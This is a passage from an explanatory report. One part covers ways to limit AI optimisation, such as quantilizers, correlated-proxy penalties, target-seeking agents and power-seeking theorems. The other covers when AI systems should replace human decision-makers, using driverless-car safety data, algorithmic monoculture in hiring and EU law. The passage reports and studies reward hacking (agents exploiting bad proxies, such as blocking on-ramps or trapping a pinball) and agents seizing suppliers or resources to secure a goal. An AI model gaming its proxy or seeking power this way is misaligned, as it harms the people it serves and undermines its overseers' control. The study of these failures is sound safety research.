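No other rule with the same cap on harm achieves a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does would break the cap if all the harm came from that action. The best a rule can do within the cap is to raise the highest-ranked actions to that limit and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

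In the city's case, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would send correct answers 96% of the time and wrong ones 4%, for a true value of 0.88, which is better than picking the best of any number of answers. With q = 0.1, it would send wrong answers 20% of the time, for a value of 0.40, which is less than the 0.45 of an unselected answer. Harm stays within the cap in both cases, but with q = 0.1 it is ten times the base's, which is too much here.

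The choice of q therefore matters. Suppose estimated values run evenly from 0 to 1 and the base's average hidden harm is k. The top fraction q has an average estimated value of 1 − q/2, so the true average is at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

| q, with k = 0.001 | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base) | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 (best guarantee) | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.895 |
| 0.002 | 0.499 |
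| 0.001 | about 0 |

This is the formula for the searcher who inspects random options until one meets her aspiration level, with harm in place of the inspection cost. The formulas match because one can run a quantilizer by satisficing, drawing actions from the base distribution until one is good enough. That takes 1/q draws on average, and the chosen action cannot do more harm than all the drawn actions would have done together.

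A designer who wants the best guarantee needs to set q to √(2k), or 4.5%, but one who only wants to improve on existing practice can use any value between 0.2% and 100%. Quantilizers suit the second aim because they offer a gain over existing practice and limit the harm they might do, without searching for the optimum.

### When the guarantee holds

The derivation requires that hidden effects are never good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the proxy overestimates true performance or underestimates it by a limited amount. If the proxy can underestimate performance without limit, copying the base or maximising outright gives a better guarantee.

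Hidden benefits can conceal harm in the base. Suppose half of what officials do has a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. Their practice looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer may keep only harmful actions, because its ranking reflects neither effect. The bound applies to gross harm, which averages 5 here, so it allows ten times that, or 50, and gives no protection against a harm of 10.

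Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a car should climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewards being far to the right, so a maximiser parks on the wrong hill. In another, a hopping robot earns points for leaning forward, so the maximiser leans until it falls over. In the third, a pinball program scores by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations and beat the maximiser in all three games.

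The quantilizers did less well against a program that copied all of the demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat that program in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. If the demonstrations are already good, copying them may be enough, and selecting the top few leaves less data to learn from.

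### Correlated proxies

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead penalise a system for its overall distance from a base policy. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true measure across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. **Reward hacking** happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The base policy is the incumbent and sets the threshold, so a policy far short of the optimum is not reward hacking if it does at least as well as the base.

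Let V be the true value of a policy and S its proxy score, and let σ_V and σ_S be their standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(V(new) − V(base))/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(S(new) − S(base))/σ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base. For single decisions, it is the sum of (new probability)²/(base probability) over all actions, minus 1, so it grows quickly when the new policy often takes actions the base rarely takes. The guarantee covers only policies that take only actions the base sometimes takes. If the gain in score exceeds the penalty, the true value must have risen too.

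For the city's quantilizer with q = 0.5, χ² is 0.96 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.24. The actual gain is 0.43. With q = 0.1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.05, and the actual loss is 0.05. The city could therefore have approved the first setting and rejected the second without working out the best setting.

To set the penalty, the system must know r, the correlation between the score and the true value, and r depends on rare events. If experts check 50 ordinary answers, there is a 36% chance that they see none of the harmful ones. The score would then match the true value perfectly in that sample, and the estimated correlation of 1 would remove the penalty. The guarantee is sound, but people whose sample missed the harmful answers may wrongly think they don't need it.

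Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on five tasks. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true measure was commuting time. The system learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it never moved. In diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin. In the language-model task, the proxy was a small scoring model and a larger one served as the true measure. The table shows performance on the true measure, where higher numbers are better.

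| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximised without a penalty | With the best χ² penalty | Trained on the true measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not given |
| Watering tomatoes (toy problem) | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

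In every task, the unrestrained system did worse than the base and the restrained one did better. In the pandemic task, the restrained system closed only about a sixth of the gap between the base and a system trained on the true measure. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true measure. A designer who doesn't know it has to rely on the theory or on trial and error, and would probably gain less.

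The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences between the actions that the new and old policies take in the same situation. In the insulin task, this failed to improve on the old policy. A slightly lower dose each time counts as a small change under this penalty, but over many doses it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty that worked also compares how often each situation arises under each policy.

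Safe policy improvement also keeps a new policy close to the existing one, but it does so because records are scarce. Here, the measure itself is wrong, so collecting more records of it would not help.

### Aiming for a target

A designer can also ask an AI system for enough rather than as much as possible. A household that needs ten pieces of fruit wants ten, not as many as a shopping program could obtain. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that receive a set of acceptable results, such as ten apples or oranges in any mixture for at most €1 each.

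The agent needs a model of its environment to work out which expected totals it could still achieve after each possible action. It then chooses so that the expected total stays within the target set. Suppose the target is a total of 100. A cautious action would allow expected totals of 0 to 60, and a bolder one would allow 140 to 200. The agent can toss a fair coin to choose between them, then aim for 60 after the cautious action or 140 after the bold one. It repeats the calculation at every later step, and the expected total remains exactly 100.

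An agent can usually hit a target in many ways, so the designer can have it favour the safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, or that keep the agent from being able to cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against minimising any such measure of risk outright, since these measures are also proxies. The agent should instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

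The guarantee concerns the average, and a household that receives six oranges one week and 14 the next may not be satisfied, so Dima and colleagues also discuss preferring actions with less variable results. A more serious limit is that the guarantee depends on the agent's model being correct, and the method requires listing all the situations that can arise. Listing them all is possible in a small planning problem but not for an agent that works on the open internet.

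*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models as they generate text. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one main objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. The model needs no retraining, and the user can change the thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation. It may not, because the method still maximises the main objective and the thresholds apply to proxy scores.

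### Good enough by drastic means

An agent with a modest goal may still use extreme methods to achieve it. Suppose a system has to keep a factory's output at or above 1,000 units a day. Taking control of the suppliers or building a second system that maximises output would make success more certain. Both methods meet the target, and the target gives the system no reason to avoid them.

According to MIRI, quantilizers can avoid this problem because maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If human managers would hand the factory to an unrestrained maximiser in one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one case in 100,000.

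*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble even from agents that do not optimise. In its Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. For every assignment of values that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. A maximiser therefore survives under about two-thirds of all assignments. Staying alive and gathering resources keep more outcomes available, so most goals favour them.

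Turner and Tadepalli prove that a decision rule can have this tendency without maximising, as long as it is "retargetable", meaning roughly that rearranging the values can redirect its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 5. Over all six orders, it picks each outcome a third of the time, so it survives two-thirds of the time, just as the maximiser does.

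The theorem is about how many possible goals lead to power-seeking, and designers do not pick goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli also note that it does not cover rules that are not retargetable, and that power-seeking is less worrying in a system that shares human interests. A quantilizer is harder to redirect than a satisficer with no base, because changing its goal does not change the base, and actions that are rare in the base stay fairly rare. But managers routinely acquire money, staff and influence, so a quantilizer that imitates them may do the same.

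### Catastrophes and repeated choices

A cap of ten times the usual harm is reassuring only if the usual harm is tiny. Suppose ordinary practice has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per decision. With q = 0.1, that chance may rise to one in 100,000. Over 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could then be as much as 63%, compared with about 10% under ordinary practice. It is also hard to show that ordinary practice is this safe, because an institution would need about three million decisions without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a million.

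Repetition causes a further problem when harm comes from a combination of actions. A series of ten trades may crash a market even if each trade is harmless on its own. If a system quantilizes each trade separately with q = 0.1, each becomes up to ten times as likely, so the whole series can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, which restores the cap of ten for the series but removes much of the benefit. If the system spreads its selection evenly over ten steps, it can exclude only about the worst 21% of actions at each step, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. For long tasks, quantilizers thus seem to offer either a strong guarantee or a large improvement, but not both.

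### Competition from unrestrained systems

Limits on how hard AI systems optimise may not last if people who adopt them lose to people who don't. In the example with evenly spread values, a quantilizer with the best q gives up only about 2% of the highest estimated value. That loss is small in most work, but in a contest where only the top score is rewarded, the maximiser would nearly always win.

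How much this matters depends on who bears the hidden harm. If customers bear it and can detect it, they have a reason to buy the restrained system. If it falls on other people, as the paint company's pollution did, the unrestrained system can drive out the restrained one even though people are worse off overall. Only a rule that binds all competitors would prevent this. The objection is weaker for courts and benefits offices, which rarely compete for cases. They can accept a restrained system on the grounds that it is better than what they do now.

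### When ordinary practice is bad

All of these methods except target-seeking treat existing behaviour as a safe starting point. If officials already do a lot of hidden harm, the guarantee weakens quickly. In the example with evenly spread values, raising the base's average harm from 0.001 to 0.2 raises the best q to about 63% and cuts the guaranteed gain over the base from 0.46 to 0.07. At an average harm of 0.5, the best q is 100%, which means copying existing practice.

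A poor base also limits what the system can discover. A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in the base, so one that learned only from the officials who ran Robodebt might never ask an employer for payslips. Carey shows that designers cannot simply lift this restriction, because demonstrations give no information about the harm of actions that nobody demonstrated. A rule that takes such actions therefore has no limit on its possible loss.

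Designers can draw the base from the most careful officials instead of all of them, or delete actions they know to be harmful before the system ranks the rest. Deleting a tenth of the base makes each remaining action only about 11% more likely, so the cap on other harms hardly rises. But someone still has to recognise the bad actions. The Dutch officials and judges in the childcare affair thought for years that they were applying the law correctly, and a base drawn from their decisions would have included demands for excessive repayments as ordinary practice.

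## When an AI system is good enough to take over a decision

An institution has to decide when to let an AI system replace its officials, however cautiously the system optimises. On one view, it should do so as soon as the system makes better decisions than the officials on average, because any delay leaves people with the worse process. On the opposing view, the system must meet a higher standard, because a measured average can omit harms that appear only when everyone uses the system or only once in many years, and because some people may have a claim to a human judge. The best data for the first view come from driverless cars, and the best-developed theory for the second comes from work on hiring.

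### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated how many lives could be lost by keeping self-driving cars off the market until they were nearly perfect.

Their model compares yearly deaths with and without such cars. Its core is roughly

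lives saved in a year = D × s × r,

where D is the number of deaths expected without self-driving cars, s is their share of all miles driven, and r is how much safer they are than human drivers. The user supplies the growth of traffic, the speed at which people buy the cars, the speed at which the cars improve, and several other inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict any of these. It works out what follows from the user's guesses.

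| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer from | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles from | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair of scenarios, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and the early launch saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

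A cruder calculation assumes that deaths without the cars stay at 37,000 a year, and that the cars' share of miles and their safety rise at a steady rate. The early launch then saves about 780,000 lives and the late one 400,000, nearly the same ratio. Only about 7% of the lives saved by the early launch are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved because many excellent cars are on the road sooner. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumptions that early sales speed up adoption and that experience on public roads makes the cars safer.

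The model also does not show that the average human driver is the right threshold. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than people at launch and still became 90% safer by 2035, launching early would save about 770,000 lives in the crude version of the model, only slightly fewer than before. Anyone who thinks a regulator should refuse such cars needs a reason from outside the model.

One reason to delay self-driving cars is that the public might not accept them. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and she thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Using the figures in the table, if a backlash would wipe out all the savings from an early launch, waiting is better when the chance of a backlash exceeds 47%. If a backlash would only delay the cars until 2040, the early launch loses much less of its advantage.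 RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

### The crash record so far

The early scenario, in which consumers could buy a self-driving car in 2020, did not come true. Companies instead run fleets of driverless taxis in a few cities. The largest body of published data comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive more than ten thousand times that distance in a year.

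| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. An earlier Waymo update, covering about 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction in such crashes.

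These cars are far more than 10% safer than the benchmark, so their record cannot show whether it would have been right to launch cars that were only slightly safer. They have been in about 180 injury crashes so far, but if the benchmark is fair, they show that a process can be far from perfect and still be much better than the one it replaces.

Waymo produced these figures itself, though it takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. It raises the human benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and the comparison leaves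 out freeways and snow.

The reduction in crashes varies widely by location. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 6.71, a reduction of 90%. In Phoenix the cars' rate is slightly lower, at 0.56, but the benchmark is only 1.95, so the reduction is 71%. A regulator who knew only the cars' own crash rates would miss most of the difference in crash reduction between the two cities.

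A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes everyone on the road, even people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.18 times the sober rate, and a car 10% safer than average crashes 6% more often than a sober driver. This is a serious problem for a standard of "slightly better than average", but it matters little at the measured level, because a car with 82% fewer crashes than average would still have 79% fewer than a sober driver.

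Waymo defends its benchmark by saying that it measures the effect on the status quo. But people who hail a driverless taxi would often have taken another taxi, so ride-hailing drivers may be the right comparison. The company says that public data on those drivers don't cover a wide enough range of outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) mentions a 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco. It also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used recent car models with modern safety equipment as a second benchmark. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for the newer ones, so better cars explain little of the gap.

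Per mile, Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% lower than the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of all crashes falls too. Rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, so they make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes (nearly half) than of the benchmark's (about a sixth). The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into a Waymo car.

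None of these objections is nearly strong enough to reverse the result for injuries on city streets. The result may not hold on freeways, in snow or for another company's cars. It also provides little evidence about deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because its cars have driven too few miles.

### One algorithm for every firm

When employers compete for the same people, a more accurate hiring process can lower the quality of hiring decisions overall. Driving is different, because a car that avoids a crash does not make other cars worse at avoiding theirs.

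Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is excellent and the other two are ordinary. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and the recruiters err independently. A vendor offers an algorithm that ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

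If both firms rely on their recruiters, the first to hire gets the excellent applicant 60% of the time. Otherwise it takes one of the ordinary ones. The other firm then hires her if its recruiter ranked her first, or ranked her second behind the person who has just gone, which happens half of the time that she is second. Her chance of being hired by one of them is

0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.88.

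If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list. One of them hires her unless the list ranks her last, so she has an 85% chance of being hired.

| Method | Chance that each firm hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% and 44% | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm, one a recruiter | 50.5% and 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% and 42.5% | 85% |

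A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it. Both then end up with worse hires than before, even though a trial inside the first firm to adopt it would have shown a gain of 6.5 points.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that for any level of accuracy among human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people without it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all traffic. The second firm loses because it no longer adds new information to the choice, and this can happen without any sudden failure of the algorithm.

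The proof needs two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second. A firm that hires second must also be better off if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in one standard model of noisy rankings. In another, the second firm gains nothing from an independent ranking, so sharing a ranking does no harm. With some kinds of noise and fifteen candidates, sharing can even be better than using an equally accurate independent ranking.

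The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, total value is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also show that the loss can in principle turn a positive total into a negative one when bad hires cost more than they produce.

Five years later, Raghavan co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), a partial defence of monoculture, which is the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind. The paper rejects the common complaint that monoculture shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. This argument is right when the number of jobs is fixed, but it is less reassuring in lending. Every bank might refuse anyone below a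 set score, and a borrower whom the shared score underrates would then get no loan anywhere.

They concede more to the objection about lost information, but argue that a designer can answer it by pooling estimates. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates whose quality they could only estimate. A single algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates picked the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Pooling would take a lot of work, because someone has to collect all the information the separate firms would have found.

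Using many human recruiters or several language models instead of one shared algorithm may also add less diversity than it seems to. Human recruiters share biases, such as favouring attractive applicants. Language models share errors too, as the votes of their committees showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warned that employers could screen out the same applicants even when they use different models.

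Firms can reduce the damage by responding to each other. If every firm interviews the same top scorers, many interviews are wasted on people who will go elsewhere. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve drastically when firms account for this overlap instead of just following the scores. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. In the setting that Hedden and Raghavan describe, the best possible result is at most twice as good as what self-interested firms reach.

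That limit would allow half of the possible value to be lost and, like the guarantees for simple auctions, does not show whether the outcome would be worse than it is now. In the example with two firms, the answer depends on how often the algorithm ranks the excellent applicant last. The recruiters do so 20% of the time. If the algorithm did so less than 12% of the time, both firms could adopt it and hire better people than before. The higher bar is therefore a 12% error rate, which is still far from perfection.

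### Harms that a good average can hide

One fault in a shared AI system can affect every case at once, whereas human officials make their mistakes separately. Suppose a medical system prevents 100 deaths a year but has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that causes 20,000. Its expected effect is a net loss of 100 lives a year. Yet it has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without the fault, and its record would then show 1,000 lives saved. Even someone who would adopt any system that is better on average should reject this one, but she could not learn that from such a record. A fleet of cars that all receive the same software update could have a similar problem, and millions of good miles before the update would not rule it out.

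People being judged will also try to game the system. When every employer uses the same algorithm, a trick that fools it works everywhere, so applicants have a strong incentive to optimise against a proxy. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a variety of tests favours people who can afford to prepare for all of them. If some colleges accepted only one entrance exam and the rest only another, a student with the money to train for both could compete in two separate pools. If every college accepted either exam, training for the second would help her much less. Gaming therefore does not clearly count for or against a shared system.

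Whether a slight average advantage is enough depends heavily on whether the institution can later stop using the system. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a system would do 10 units of good a year and a 30% chance that it would do 20 units of harm, and that the institution would find out which after a year of use. The expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit a year.

| Policy over ten years | Expected total |
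|---|---|
| Adopt fully, with no way back | 10 |
| Adopt fully, and drop the system after a year if it does harm | 64 |
| Use it for a tenth of cases for a year, then decide | 63.1 |

Adopting an AI system at once is slightly better than a small trial if the institution can reverse the decision, but gives up most of the value if it can't. A court that has let its experienced clerks go, or a company that has stopped training recruiters, may be unable to return to the old process even though no rule forbids it.

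A person's claim to be heard by a human judge does not depend on accuracy. It is stronger against a court than against a taxi company, because a driver does not judge the pedestrians he avoids. It is also weaker where the existing institution never offered a hearing, and many applicants already get a form letter from someone who spent a minute on their file. In the trial of AI job interviews, most applicants who had a choice preferred the AI, so people do not always want a human to hear them. But a human still decided whether to offer those applicants a job, and one person's willingness to give up a hearing does not remove another's right to one.

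### Deciders and forecasters in use

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on paper. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The incumbent is a human arbitrator who reads the same documents. Comparing the two on cost and speed is simple, but accuracy is much harder to measure. Scoring the system by how often it agrees with past human awards would treat the incumbent as ideal and penalize the system for correcting human mistakes. A better test would give experienced arbitrators the system's award and a human's award for the same dispute, without telling them which is which.

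Amsterdam spent years building a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and tried hard to remove bias from it. The city then compared the model with its caseworkers in a pilot on real applications. The model showed new biases and was no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look, so the city dropped it. If the city had compared the model only with an ideal of fairness, it would still have rejected the model, but would not have learned whether its caseworkers were any fairer.

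The AI interviewer in the Philippines was also compared with the recruiters it would replace, and it outperformed them. Neither comparison tested what would happen if every city or every recruiter adopted the same system.

A forecasting system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public contest. A ministry considering the system would have to compare it with the ministry's own analysts, on the questions they face, rather than with the contest's entrants. If those analysts are about as good as the average entrant, the ministry should not reject the system because a few top forecasters can beat it.

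### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders draw heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid the restriction by having a clerk confirm whatever the computer recommends.

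The EU's AI Act will add requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, suitable accuracy and human oversight for many systems used in hiring, public benefits and the courts. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias each year and to notify applicants.

These rules govern how an organisation makes decisions, and none of them requires a system to decide better than the people it replaces. A system can therefore comply and still make worse decisions than they did. It can also be unlawful despite making better decisions on average, as Robodebt would have been even if it had made fewer errors than the officers it replaced. Some people want automated systems held to a higher standard, and the law already provides part of that standard through the right to contest a decision. It does much less for people harmed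 by a bad human process while a better automated one is awaiting approval.

### Terms that both sides could accept

People who favor adopting AI systems early and people who favor a higher bar can agree on how to introduce a particular system even if they disagree on principle. They would first need to measure how often the existing process makes errors on the same kinds of case in the same place, and how much it harms the people it judges. The San Francisco and Phoenix figures show how much can depend on this baseline.

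People deciding whether to hand a decision to an AI system need to state in advance the margin by which it must outperform the existing process. Someone who wants only an average improvement can set the margin at zero, as long as the estimate is reliable. Someone who worries about monoculture or hidden faults will want a larger margin, and should say how much larger and why. In the hiring example, recruiters ranked the excellent applicant last 20% of the time, and a system that did so 10% of the time would have been good enough.

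The rarer the harm, the longer it takes to show that a system meets the required margin. Suppose regulators want 95% confidence that driverless cars cause at least 20% fewer crashes or deaths than people do. If the cars have none in n million miles, their true rate is probably below 3/n per million miles, so n must exceed 3 divided by 80% of the human rate. The death rate in the table is a rough national figure.

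| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 18 million |
| Deaths alone | about 0.012 | about 320 million |

Real cars will have some crashes, so testing them will take more miles than this. Only driverless cars on the road can produce evidence about deaths, so a regulator can't demand that evidence before allowing any of them. But a regulator who allows unlimited use after a million clean miles knows almost nothing about how often the cars will kill people. Staged use avoids both mistakes, because each stage is large enough to reveal harms too rare to show up in the previous one and small enough to limit the damage. The first stage can also begin early, which was Kalra and Groves's main concern.

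Leaving perhaps a tenth of cases, chosen at random, with the existing process would keep the comparison up to date as applicants learn to game the system. It would also preserve some independent judgment and keep trained people in place, without whom the institution could not return to the old process. The institution should decide beforehand which result would make it stop using the AI system, who has the power to stop it, and who will pay to restore the old process. That power should not belong to the vendor or to an official whose budget depends on the savings.

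A person who insists on a human judge will accept these terms only if she can get one with the time and authority to overturn the result. If 1,000 people a month ask for a review and one official handles them all in 160 working hours, each review gets less than ten minutes. An institution should compare the system with the existing process again after including the cost of proper reviews, because the system may save less than expected.
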